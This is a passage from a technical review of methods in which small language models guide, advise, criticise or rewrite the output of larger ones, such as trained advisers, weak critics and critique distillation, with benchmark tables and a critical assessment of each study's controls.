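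Variety can also come from a fixed list. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) added text to GPT-4o-mini's prompts for Python problems. Problem-solving instructions from a predefined pool raised pass@100 from 82.1% to 89.9%, while grammatical but irrelevant text left it slightly lower, at 81.6%. In further tests, ideas relevant to the question helped most, and unrelated ideas or repeating the question exactly didn't help. So the added text has to be relevant as well as different, and an orthogonality score doesn't measure relevance.

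### Running it without an answer key

The program selects where to intervene by checking the target's answers against the correct ones, not by detecting a fall in effective rank. This is acceptable in a study of whether failed reasoning can be rescued, or when generating training data from problems with known answers. A user with a new problem would have to insert probes into every solution or find another way to detect failure.

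Classifiers can detect failures from hidden states, but imperfectly. Using only the first step, those in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* ranked a failing answer as riskier than a successful one 79% of the time for one model and 69% for another, where guessing would give 50%. Tian and colleagues use low rank together with the model's uncertainty to decide when a small model should hand a step to a larger one, so rank may be useful as a warning even if it doesn't cause the failure.

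A user would also need to pick out the correct answer, and voting may not do it. Suppose the target's usual approach never solves a certain problem, while another approach succeeds 30% of the time. If probes move half of 16 attempts to the other approach, the chance of at least one success rises from zero to 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. But on average only 2.4 of the 16 answers are correct, so the vote picks a wrong answer if more attempts agree on it than on the correct one. The study of prompts for GPT-4o-mini also found, in theory and in experiments, that the benefits of diversity can disappear under majority voting.

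Spectral Orthogonal Exploration needs the target's hidden states, so it can't be used with commercial models that return only text. The computation is fast. In an optimised implementation, one intervention takes about 0.46 seconds (0.21 for sampling from the two models, 0.18 for computing hidden states and 0.07 for scoring). This adds 12.8% to the average of 3.6 seconds per problem. However, the paper describes resuming from three cuts, and three interventions in sequence would add about 38%.

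Wang and colleagues divide their method's accuracy by 1.128 to allow for the extra time, and the method still beats ordinary sampling on all five mathematics benchmarks. This correction is harsh for a single intervention, because it removes about 11% of the solved problems, and running 11% fewer attempts would usually lose fewer. Dividing by 1.38 would still leave a clear lead on the two AIME sets, but would nearly erase or reverse the lead on the other three.

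### Is difference more useful than accuracy?

The broader idea behind the method is that a guide should be judged by how much its failures differ from the target model's. Even an accurate guide would tend to propose the approach that has just failed if it reasons similarly to the target. This is why the method pairs Qwen with a model from another family.

A less reliable guide can be more useful if it proposes new approaches more often. Suppose guide A proposes a new approach in 5% of its probes, and 80% of its new approaches are sound. Guide B proposes a new approach in 50% of its probes, but only 20% of them are sound. On a problem where the target's own approach is hopeless, a probe from A leads to a sound approach 4% of the time and a probe from B 10% of the time.

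A does better on problems where the target's own approach was right, leading it to an unsound approach 1% of the time, compared with 40% for B. Wang and colleagues don't test this case because they intervene only after a wrong answer, so their experiment measures the benefits of being different but misses most of the harm.

The results show that a guide doesn't need to be able to solve the problems. Gemma solves 6.7% of AIME 2025 and the target solves 33.7%, but Gemma's randomly chosen probes raised the number of problems the target solved from 6 to 10. An eight-token probe is also too short to contain a solution to a hard problem.

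Wang and colleagues go further and argue that the probe transfers hardly any information, since its eight tokens barely shift the average of an 8,192-token context. But the average is a poor measure of influence, because the method depends on a few tokens redirecting thousands of later ones. Even a short probe like "Let A = (0, 0)" can be a substantial hint, and a weak model can usefully suggest trying coordinates even if it can't carry out the algebra. The gains could therefore come from the guide supplying a little mathematical knowledge as well as variety.

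*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) makes the related theoretical argument that a weak supervisor's accuracy does not measure its value to the model it trains. A direct test for steering would compare equally accurate guides that differ in how often they make the same mistakes as the target. Just trying more pairs of models can't settle the question, because a new guide usually differs from the old one in both its accuracy and how often it shares the target's mistakes.

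## Advisor Models, in which a small trained model gives written advice

In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train a small open model to write advice for a target, a commercial model whose weights they can't change. The advisor reads the task and writes a few sentences, and the target reads both and answers. The answer's score becomes the advisor's reward, so the advisor can learn which suggestions help that particular target. A revised version of the paper with newer targets appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

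### How the adviser learns

Training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The adviser writes several pieces of advice for the same task, and a program scores the answer the target gives with each one. Training then makes the adviser more likely to write the advice that led to above-average scores and less likely to write the rest.

The size of each adjustment depends on the reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four pieces of advice leads to a correct answer and earns a reward of 1, while the other three lead to wrong answers and earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful advice then gets a value of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every value is zero and the adviser learns nothing from that task.

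The target's answers are partly random, so good advice sometimes gets a low score. Averaging the scores of several answers for each piece of advice would reduce this noise, but Asawa and colleagues found the extra calls to the target too expensive. The method needs only the target's answers and a way to score them.

The idea has two direct predecessors. *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting* (2023) trained a small model to write a hint for each input, starting from example hints that people had annotated or simple rules had selected. *Matryoshka Pilot* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used a small controller to break a complex task into parts and guide a larger model through them over several turns. An earlier version, from 2024, reported average gains over the best competing methods of 3.2% on reasoning, 7.5% on planning and 5.8% on personalisation.

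### Advice before, after or during the attempt

Two of the three versions of Advisor Models differ in when the adviser gives its advice. In the two-step version, the adviser writes its advice before the target attempts the task. In the three-step version, the target attempts the task, the adviser comments on the attempt, and the target revises it.

The first attempt gives some protection against harmful advice. The target already has a complete solution in its context, so bad advice does damage only if the target abandons something correct. In the two-step version, bad advice can shape the answer from the first word. The adviser's job is also easier, because it can check existing work instead of planning from scratch. Making a first attempt means calling the target twice for every question, although during training the program can generate the first attempts once and reuse them.

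The multi-turn version is for agents, which act in a series of steps. In the software experiments, the adviser gives new advice after every five actions the target takes, based on what happened. Asawa and colleagues also let the target determine when to call the adviser, but frontier models rarely called it.

### Calculating taxes

Each case in the tax section of the RuleArena benchmark gives a person's details and the complete filing instructions, and the target must calculate the exact amount the person owes or is due back. Asawa and colleagues used the three-step version, training the adviser on 75 cases and testing it on 25. In the 2025 paper, the adviser for this task was Qwen3-8B, which is newer and slightly larger than the Qwen2.5-7B used for most other tasks.

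| System | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini alone | 64.8 |
| With a prompt optimised by GEPA | 58.4 |
| With the untrained adviser | 52.0 |
| With the trained adviser | 76.8 |

(GEPA is a program that repeatedly rewrites a single fixed prompt in the light of the target's mistakes.)

The trained adviser's 12-point gain amounts to three more correct cases out of 25. Every score is a multiple of 0.8, which is consistent with running each system on the cases five times, but repeated runs don't make up for the small number of cases. GPT-4.1 mini alone scored 56% in the 2025 version of the paper, also on 25 cases, so scores on a test of this size can easily shift by several points.

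The 2025 version also reports that on the tax, translation and mathematics tasks, the target often copied the adviser's output word for word. When it copies, the adviser is doing the task itself. Copying could explain why an untrained adviser does so much damage and why a trained one helps. It would also mean that the first attempt offers limited protection, since the target too readily replaces its own work with the adviser's. Testing the trained adviser without the target would show how much the target contributes.

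### Moving an adviser to another target

Because advice is ordinary text, an adviser trained with a cheap model can advise an expensive one without further training. The tax adviser raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.2% to 85.6%, a larger gain than it gave GPT-4.1 mini. Without advice, GPT-5.2 scored only 2.4 points higher than GPT-4.1 mini, so it had nearly as much room to improve, and it may have been better at carrying out the advice.

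The second test of transfer is translation into English from Kalamang, a Papuan language with very little written material. The prompt contains the passage along with translations of similar words and phrases from a single book. The score, chrF, measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation character by character, with a maximum of 100. The adviser learned with GPT-4o mini as its target and then advised the other two:

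| Target | Alone | With the adviser | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 | 12.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 1.6 |

The better the target is at Kalamang, the less it gains. All three end up between 45 and 48, which is what one would expect if the adviser brought each target up to roughly the same level and GPT-5 was already there. GPT-5's score is still far from the maximum, so it has room to improve, but this adviser can apparently provide little of the improvement. (Some of the difference may also come from the adviser having learned to phrase its advice for GPT-4o mini.)

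The goal of the software experiments was to make an agent faster. The tasks were to fix bugs in Tenacity, a Python library, and training used only bugs that Gemini 2.5 Flash had fixed at least once in five unaided attempts. A failed attempt earned a reward of 0, and a successful one earned 0.5 plus a bonus for using fewer steps, so a fix that took 20 of the 40 permitted steps earned 0.75 and one that took 10 earned 0.875.

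The adviser cut the average number of steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the target model it was trained with, from 19.1 to 14.4, or 24.6%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average fell from 31.7 to 26.3, or 17%. The conference abstract of *How to Train Your Advisor* mistakenly gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's 24.6% as the reduction for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 already needed few steps, and its average fell from 8.1 to 7.1 while it fixed about the same share of bugs.

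### What the adviser learns from rewards

Personalisation shows most clearly what an adviser can contribute. Asawa and colleagues gave each of five users a preferred length for book and film reviews, between 10 and 1,000 words, without stating it in the prompt. The reward was

1 / (1 + |length − preferred length| / preferred length)

so a 150-word review for someone who wants 100 words earns 0.67. Before training, the adviser recommended 500 to 600 words for a user called Matei, who wanted 10. After training it recommended 8 to 10 words.

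With the adviser, GPT-4o mini's average reward reached 0.94, compared with about 0.47 for the model alone in the 2025 version. GPT-4o mini could not have closed that gap by reasoning harder, because the information it needed was available only through the rewards. The same adviser raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average reward from 0.43 to 0.84.

The adviser even beat a prompt that listed every user's preference. In a version with 100 users, the target scored 0.62 without the list, 0.63 with it, and 0.85 with the adviser. Much of the difficulty seems to be finding one entry in a long list and following it, so a stricter comparison would show the target only the current user's preference.

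Training also seems to have taught the software adviser what advice is useful in a particular setting. Before training, its advice for one bug was a four-part plan with sample code. After training, it advised the target to look at one property first and included a search command for finding it. All the tasks came from one library, so the adviser could also learn how that library was organized.

If advisers mainly supply information of this kind, they should help little with ordinary mathematics. On MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter adviser did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's performance. In the paper's 2025 version, GPT-4o mini solved only 62% of the problems, so it had plenty of room to improve, although Asawa and colleagues attribute the result to frontier models being already "maxed-out" on such problems. A likelier reason is that the rewards didn't teach the small model to solve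 problems that GPT-4o mini couldn't. An adviser therefore seems to help only when the target has room to improve and the adviser can learn something the target doesn't know.

Training the target model directly works better when researchers can do it. Asawa and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B to advise Qwen2.5-7B on Kalamang, and separately trained the 7B model by reinforcement learning. The 7B model scored 31.2 alone, 39.0 with the adviser and 42.4 after its own training, so the adviser produced about 70% of the improvement that training did. The adviser here is certainly smaller than its target, which readers can't confirm when the target is an OpenAI model because OpenAI doesn't publish its models' sizes.

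### Newer targets

Two papers from the second half of 2026 test small advisers on stronger systems. Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *AdviSD*, used Qwen3-8B to advise Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their tests included BFCL-v3, which measures whether an agent calls the right software tools with the right inputs over several turns. The adviser could comment before every response or stay silent. These are the average scores on 320 tasks, in percent:

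| Adviser | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 54.9 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| A second copy of the target | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on rewards, as in Advisor Models | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-8B trained with AdviSD | 67.8 | 63.1 |

The third row is a control that most steering experiments lack. Claude gained more from advice written by another copy of itself than from a small adviser trained on rewards alone. For Gemini the small adviser was better, but only by about two points. So some of the benefit of an adviser may come just from having a model stop and write advice at each turn. The AdviSD adviser beat the second copy of both targets, which shows that training a small model can add something the target doesn't provide for itself. (The second copy had no training on these tasks, and the small advisers did.)

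AdviSD adds more specific feedback to the rewards. After an imperfect attempt, a model reviews what happened and suggests where the advice should have been different. Suppose an agent searches for flights reliably but guesses the passenger's identification number when booking. The reviewing model might suggest telling the agent to look up the number, which would fix the failure. It might also suggest more detailed advice about the search, even though this wouldn't affect the result.

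The program filters out corrections of the second kind by having the adviser model estimate the probability of the target's actual response with and without the advice in the prompt. It keeps a correction only if the two estimates differ enough, or if the adviser had stayed silent. When Agrawal and colleagues kept the same number of corrections at random, the scores were 62.9% and 60.6%, so a good part of the gain comes from which corrections are kept.

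The trained advisers also helped on new tasks and with new target models. On four unfamiliar benchmarks, the AdviSD advisers raised the average score by 2.7 points for Gemini and 3.6 for Claude, while advisers trained on rewards alone added less than one point. An adviser trained with one company's model also improved the other company's model, though by less than an adviser trained for that target model.

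*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter adviser on the financial research agent of Samaya, Koyluoglu's employer. The agent already led the public FrontierFinance benchmark, which is scored using experts' checklists. Koyluoglu trained the adviser without reinforcement learning, first running the agent on 1,819 training questions under each of four strategies. A larger model then used the graded results to choose the advice that would have helped most, and the adviser learned to predict that advice from the question alone.

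The agent met 56.6% of the criteria with the adviser, up from 52.9% without it. At its own high-effort setting, the agent met 56.0% without an adviser, so the adviser's advantage over using more computation is mostly its lower cost, $1.14 a question compared with $1.81. Running every question under every strategy to train the adviser would cost roughly $7,000 at about a dollar a run, and the savings would cover that after about 11,000 questions.

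The advice that mattered most came from a list of 103 fixed instructions, such as covering every company the question names. When Koyluoglu removed these instructions from the larger model's advice, the whole gain disappeared. In a simulated shop, by contrast, general advice to select every required option didn't help a 4-billion-parameter agent, but naming the exact buttons to click did. A simple text-matching rule can extract those options from the request, so this part of the advice didn't require a second language model.

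### When untrained advice helps and when it harms

The untrained adviser lowered GPT-4.1 mini's tax score by almost 13 points. The other drops were smaller. Gemini and Claude lost about two points or less on BFCL-v3, and an untrained Llama 3.1 8B lowered GPT-4o mini's Kalamang score from 33.2 to 32.6. Advice from a weak model can therefore lower the target's score, even when the target is free to ignore it.

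But Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *ExecTune*, found that untrained advice helped. They used Qwen3-1.7B to write strategies for two older Claude models and compared several ways of training it, including the Advisor Models method. The target is Claude 3.5 Haiku on GSM8K and Claude 3 Haiku on the two programming tests:

| System | GSM8K | KodCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained guide alone | 73.4 | 47.5 | 71.4 |
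| Target alone | 70.9 | 68.7 | 73.2 |
| Target with untrained guide | 73.5 | 72.6 | 79.3 |
| Target with guide trained as in Advisor Models | 84.6 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| Target with ExecTune guide | 93.6 | 84.0 | 91.5 |

On GSM8K the guide was better than the target before any training, so the target may have benefited simply from the guide's arithmetic. KodCode is more informative because the guide was 21 points worse than the target there, yet its untrained strategies added 4 points and its trained ones added 11 to 15. Perhaps any reasonable plan makes an older model work more methodically. If so, a plan written by the target itself might have helped as much.

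The Advisor Models method worked on the tasks the advisor was trained on but transferred poorly to others. An advisor trained on KodCode problems did barely better on HumanEval than an untrained one.

ExecTune changes the reward in two ways. A judge model checks that the strategy doesn't contain the final answer, which should limit copying. ExecTune also subtracts a penalty whenever the target does worse with the strategy than alone. The penalty matters because GRPO only compares strategies with one another, so if every strategy in a group makes the target worse, the least harmful one still counts as a success.

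Before this training, the guide learned from strategies that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, had written and that the target had used successfully. Some of the knowledge the guide passes on therefore comes from Sonnet 4.5, which makes the result less relevant to oversight.

### Small models that direct larger ones

A small model can also decide how larger ones divide up the work. In *Weak-for-Strong* (2025), a weak model writes a program that specifies how a strong model should tackle a type of task, for example which prompts to use and in what order. The strong model runs the program on sample problems, and the weak model uses the accuracy and errors to revise it. Reinforcement learning trains the weak model to make better revisions. The weak model never comments on individual questions, so it doesn't need to understand them well, but it does need sample problems with known answers.

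In other systems, the small model directs several larger ones. The 8-billion-parameter model in *ToolOrchestra* (2025) calls stronger language models as tools and chooses among them using written descriptions of each one's strengths. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) trains a model to split a task into parts, write instructions for each part and decide which of the larger models receive one another's outputs. After training, the combined system outperformed each larger model working alone.

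The larger models' different strengths also help explain results like that. Suppose two models each solve 60% of problems and their failures are independent. At least one succeeds on 84% of problems (1 − 0.4²), so a director that always picked the right one would gain 24 points without improving either model's reasoning. Choosing well requires knowing which model is good at what, and a small model can learn that from rewards, much as an adviser learns how long Matei wants a review to be.

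## Weak critics and correctors, which respond to what the larger model has written

A critic reads the target's draft before commenting, as the adviser does in the three-step version of Advisor Models. Jin and colleagues argue that this role suits a weak overseer. Other methods rely on the weak model's labels, preferences or verdicts on whole answers, which are likely to be noisy or systematically wrong on tasks beyond its ability. A critic can be useful without finding every error or planning the revision, for example by noting that the response should be safer. Jin and colleagues compare this with ordinary use of AI models, where people can often give useful feedback on answers to problems they couldn't solve themselves.

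The argument requires that the critique not mislead the target, which can be hard to guarantee. A weak model can safely suggest checking a boundary case, because the target loses little if the case is fine, but it needs to be able to judge the second step before it can safely say that step is wrong. So the argument works best for general suggestions, which also give the target the least information.

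Writing useful comments on a solution isn't always easier than judging whether it is right. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter critic on sample critiques and tested it on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's solutions to AIME 2025 problems. The critic correctly classified 78.9% of the solutions as right or wrong, compared with 71.5% when that model judged its own work. But the model's score rose from 49.2% to 51.4% when it revised with the critic's comments, and to 52.1% when it revised with its own. The critic's feedback typically located an error without explaining how to fix it.

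### Answer, critique, revision

Jin and colleagues first tested weak critics on frozen targets. In each chain, the strong model S answers a question x, the weak model W criticises the answer a, and the strong model uses the critique c to write a revised answer r:

a = S(x), c = W(x, a), r = S(x, a, c)

They ran up to 16 of these chains independently for each question and scored only the revised answers. On GPQA Diamond and IFEval, Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, criticised Phi-4-14B. On AIME 2024 and 2025, Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B.

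| Test | Pass@1 alone | Pass@1 with critic | Pass@16 alone | Pass@16 with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| IFEval | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

The AIME critic solves only 40.0% of the problems by itself, so it is a weak overseer. But the gain is two problems out of 60 at pass@1 and pass@16, and there is no gain at pass@2 or pass@4.

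On GPQA Diamond, pass@1 rises by about three questions out of 198. The larger rise in pass@16 could come from more varied answers, since Phi-4 tends to repeat its wrong answers and a comment that makes it reconsider may push it to another of the four options. Pass@1 clearly improves only on IFEval, where it rises by 10.5 points, or about 57 of the 541 prompts.

To test whether critique quality matters, Jin and colleagues took one critique from the first k chains and paired it with all k of the target's first answers. The "best" critique came from a chain where a wrong answer became right, the "worst" from one where a right answer became wrong, and the "random" one from any chain.

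| Critique | GPQA pass@1 | GPQA pass@16 | IFEval pass@1 | IFEval pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 77.8 |
| A new one for each answer | 52.0 | 90.4 | 72.1 | 90.8 |
| Best, reused | 51.5 | 92.4 | 73.8 | 90.9 |
| Random, reused | 52.0 | 87.4 | 71.3 | 88.5 |
| Worst, reused | 51.5 | 83.3 | 68.3 | 88.0 |

At pass@16, the three reused critiques rank in the expected order on both tests. Jin and colleagues conclude that critique quality is central and that a good critique can help with drafts other than the one it was written for. However, they chose the critiques by their results. The best critique had already led to a correct answer on the same question, so some of its advantage comes from how it was selected. The experiment shows that critiques differ in their effects, but not that the good ones can be identified without knowing the answers.

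The pass@1 figures are also hard to interpret. With a single chain there is only one critique to choose from, so the best, random and worst conditions should have the same score. The scores are nearly identical on GPQA Diamond but range from 68.3% to 73.8% on IFEval, which the described procedure doesn't explain.

### Would a second attempt have done as well?

Even the worst critiques raise IFEval from 61.6% to 68.3%, nearly two thirds of the gain from ordinary critiques. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the target reading its draft again. A model that sees its draft next to the instructions may notice a comma it was supposed to avoid, whatever the critic wrote. (The worst critiques may not all be bad, though. For many prompts, probably no critique had turned a right answer into a wrong one, so there was no harmful critique to choose.)

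The obvious control is to have the target revise its draft with no critique, or with a fixed request to check the answer. Jin and colleagues include neither. They also don't match the amount of computation. They describe the gains as going beyond what more sampling provides, but each guided chain uses two answers from the target and each unguided attempt uses one. A fairer comparison sets eight guided chains against 16 unguided answers:

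| Test | 16 unguided answers | 8 guided chains |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| IFEval | 77.8 | 88.1 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 86.7 | 85.0 |

The lead on GPQA Diamond shrinks from 6.6 points to 2.5, and on AIME the guided system falls one problem behind. Most of the gain on IFEval remains, so extra sampling can't explain it, though revision without a critic still could.

Ning, Li and Yu (2026) show in *Revision or Re-Solving?* how misleading it can be to leave out a control of this kind. They compared how a stronger model performed when it revised a weaker model's draft, when it answered from scratch, and when it received the same request to revise but with a draft that had the right format and no content.

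On GPQA Diamond, Gemini Flash scored 87.4% when it revised GPT-4o-mini's drafts, which had scored 33.3%, and 89.9% when it answered from scratch. In competitive programming, the stronger model scored higher when asked to revise an empty stub of code than when it answered from scratch, by 26 points for one pair of models and 43 for the other. It scored significantly lower with the weaker model's real drafts than with the empty stub. The weak models wrote drafts rather than comments, so these results don't carry over directly to critics. But they show that asking for a revision can help a lot even when there is nothing useful to revise, at least when the output has to meet formal requirements, as it does on IFEval.

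Other researchers have run such controls on critiques, with mixed results. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) points out that three rounds of self-criticism take seven calls to the model, so the fair comparison is a majority vote over seven independent answers. For models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, repeated sampling beat two well-known self-criticism methods with the same number of tokens. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) compares revision with and without an explicit self-critique, which is close to the control that Jin and colleagues lack. The critique helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B slightly, raising accuracy from 65.0% to 67.5% on one set of contest problems and from 44.9% to 47.2% on OlympiadBench.

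Outside critics have done better in some tests. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), comments on reasoning steps beat a vote over five answers by 5.0 points on GPQA and 8.3 on LiveCodeBench, with roughly equal computation. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reports that agents in a simulated shop and a simulated science laboratory gained more reward from a second attempt when they received a critique. The critics in these two studies came from the target's model family or were trained alongside the target, so the results don't show that a much weaker critic would do as well.

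The critic's strength may matter less than expected. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) tested critics and targets of several sizes on writing tasks. A judge model rated the larger critics' comments higher, but those comments didn't reliably lead to better revisions. When different targets received the same critique, the larger ones followed it more closely and improved more. This fits Jin and colleagues' view that a strong model can make good use of a modest hint.

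### Training critics by their effect on the target

A critic, like an adviser, can learn which comments help by being rewarded for the target's results. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a programming critic this way and then used it to help a stronger model, GPT-4o.

The critic was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and during training it criticised programs written by a frozen copy of the same model. It first learned to imitate critiques written with access to the results of running each program. GRPO then rewarded it whenever the revised program passed all its tests. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, revisions based on its critiques fixed 3.5% of solutions and broke 3.0% after imitation alone. After reinforcement learning, they fixed 4.7% and broke 0.9%. Much of the improvement therefore came from breaking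 fewer correct programs.

These are the results on CodeContests with GPT-4o as the target, as percentages of all problems:

| Critic | Solved | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.61 | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.24 | 3.52 | 3.88 |
| GPT-4o itself | 20.97 | 2.30 | 1.94 |
| Trained Qwen2.5-Coder | 23.03 | 4.97 | 2.55 |
| GPT-4o itself, five rounds | 20.61 | 3.39 | 3.39 |
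| Trained Qwen2.5-Coder, five rounds | 25.45 | 7.88 | 3.03 |

The critic solves only 7.9% of these problems by itself, so it is much weaker than the model it criticises. The comparison with GPT-4o criticising itself also controls for the effect of a second attempt, and self-criticism gains almost nothing. These results are better evidence that weak critics can help than the frozen-model results on GPQA Diamond or AIME, although one round of criticism gains only about four problems out of 165.

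The benefit didn't extend to every test. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o scored 32.3% alone, 33.4% with the trained critic, 34.8% with its own critiques and 35.4% with the untrained critic. On a set of basic Python problems, the trained critic made almost no difference. The critic and the target were about equally good at both of these tests, so the critic was clearly the weaker model only on CodeContests.

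Xie and colleagues also give a simple model of repeated criticism. Let u be the chance that a revision repairs a wrong solution and v the chance that it spoils a right one. If a share p of solutions is right before a round, the share afterwards is

p(1 − v) + (1 − p)u

If u and v stay constant, repeated rounds bring this share to u / (u + v), wherever it starts. A critic with u = 0.3 and v = 0.1 would eventually bring accuracy to 75%, and one with u = 0.15 and v = 0.3 would bring it to 33%.

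The trained critic's first round with GPT-4o implies that u is about 0.06 and v about 0.12. At those rates, five rounds would raise accuracy to 29%, but it reached only 25.45%. Later rounds helped less, presumably because the unsolved problems that remained were harder.

Before training any critics, Xie and colleagues compared untrained critics of different sizes and concluded that a critic less capable than its target usually does harm. Their figures don't really support this. Of the three pairings with a smaller critic, the target's score fell by 9% in relative terms in one, stayed the same in another and rose by 30% in the third. These critics also saw the results of running the programs, and the targets solved so few problems that a 9% change may be one problem.

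Tang and colleagues gave their mathematics critic a reward of one point for correctly judging a solution. When it correctly identified a wrong solution, they added a reward proportional to the share of the target's revised solutions that were right. With this critic, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's score on AIME 2025 rose from 49.1% to 56.3% after one revision, compared with 50.0% when the target criticised itself.

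Most of that gain came before Tang and colleagues added the second reward. A critic rewarded only for correct judgements already brought the target to 55.1%. This complicates the claim that a critic needn't be able to judge. Fine-tuning had improved the critic's judgements without making its comments useful, but reinforcement learning seems to have improved both together. (This critic is as large as its target. For stronger targets, including QwQ-32B, Tang and colleagues used it to discard doubtful solutions before a majority vote.)

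Both training methods require problems whose solutions can be checked. Xie and colleagues used about 18,800 programming problems with tests, and Tang and colleagues used mathematics problems with known answers. Neither critic needs tests or answers after training, so the approach could suit an overseer who has many solved problems and faces similar unsolved ones.

### Training the target to act as if it had read the critique

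Jin and colleagues leave the critic as it is and train the target. Their method, on-policy critique distillation, is meant to give the target the benefit of critiques without needing a critic afterwards. "On-policy" means that the training text consists of the target's own current answers. Each round of training, or epoch, has four steps:

1. The target writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model criticises each one.
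2. The target revises each answer using its critique.
3. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance.
4. Training adjusts the target so that, without the critique, its next-token probabilities move closer to those it had with the critique.

In the fourth step, the teacher is a fixed copy of the target with the critique f in its context, and the student is the copy in training, which sees only the question x. Both read the original answer y token by token, and the loss for that answer is

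Σ KL( student(· | x, earlier tokens of y) ‖ teacher(· | x, f, earlier tokens of y) )

where the sum runs over the tokens of y. Suppose the answer applies a formula for ideal gases and the critique suggests checking whether the gas is ideal. At the point where the formula begins, the student might give it a probability of 0.8 and give 0.2 to a word that starts a check. With the critique in view, the teacher might give 0.4 and 0.6. The loss at that token is 0.2 log(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.33, and reducing it makes the student more likely to check unprompted.

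This gives the target much more detailed feedback than a single reward for a whole answer. The weak model's comment only changes which of the target's own continuations become more likely, so the weak model never supplies text for the target to imitate.

On IFEval, Phi-4's average accuracy over eight answers rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still there at the end of training. The frozen model had reached 72.1% with a critic, so training captured about two thirds of that improvement. (The critic in the training experiment had some fine-tuning of its own, so the comparison is approximate.)

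The reasoning experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base as the target and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the critic, with 129 GPQA questions for training and 121 for testing, none from the Diamond set. Accuracy started at 38.2%, peaked at 42.7% in the sixth epoch and ended at 39.3% after the tenth, a final gain of about one question. Jin and colleagues highlight the peak accuracy together with a rise in pass@8 from 70.3% to 76.9%, but the two figures come from different epochs, and pass@8 was 73.6% when accuracy peaked. They attribute the unsteady results to the precision that scientific reasoning requires, which makes weak critiques a noisier training signal.

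The filter is the main obstacle to using this method for oversight. Jin and colleagues present the method for cases where reliable labels are unavailable or too hard for a weak supervisor to provide. But the filter checks whether the revised answer is correct, and an overseer who can check this already has the label.

In the method's defence, it uses correct answers only to choose which critiques to keep, and the target never trains on those answers directly. Some tasks are also much easier to check than to do. A program can check whether a response follows IFEval's instructions, and tests can check code, even if the weak model could not produce a correct answer itself. Critiques of a frozen target need no filter. Jin and colleagues list better ways of estimating a critique's quality as future work, and a method that did this without correct answers would largely answer the objection.

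For now, though, anyone who can run the filter could also train the target by rewarding correct answers. Jin and colleagues don't report results for that or any other training method. They also don't test whether the critiques are necessary. The filter can keep a critique of a draft that was already correct, or one that the target didn't use when it fixed its error. A useful control would be to have the target revise its drafts without a critic, then train on the correct revisions in the same way.

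### Correctors, which rewrite the target's text

A corrector replaces the target's words instead of commenting on them, so the target cannot reject a bad change. *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* (Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, LMCor, in which a model with 250 million parameters reads the input and several drafts from a large model, then writes the final version. The large model has finished by then, so LMCor edits its output rather than steering its reasoning. The paper tests LMCor on grammar correction, translation, summarisation and turning data into text, none of which involves much reasoning.

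Vernikos and colleagues trained the grammar corrector on drafts from a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters, then used it with two other sizes. The scores combine precision and recall, with more weight on precision:

| Target | Alone | With the corrector |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 48.6 | 61.9 |
| PaLM 62B | 59.9 | 62.5 |
| PaLM 540B | 65.4 | 65.2 |

The small model scored 59.4 when trained to correct grammar without any drafts. Combining it with PaLM 62B therefore beat both models alone, but the small model did not improve PaLM 540B's results. On summarisation, the small model did slightly better without the large model's drafts than with them.

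*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that corrects the target's answer while the target is still writing. After the target writes each sentence, a small corrector either copies or replaces it, and the target continues from the corrected text. An earlier system, Aligner, rewrote whole answers at the end. Correcting each sentence as it appears keeps an early mistake from spoiling later steps and leaves more of the work to the target.

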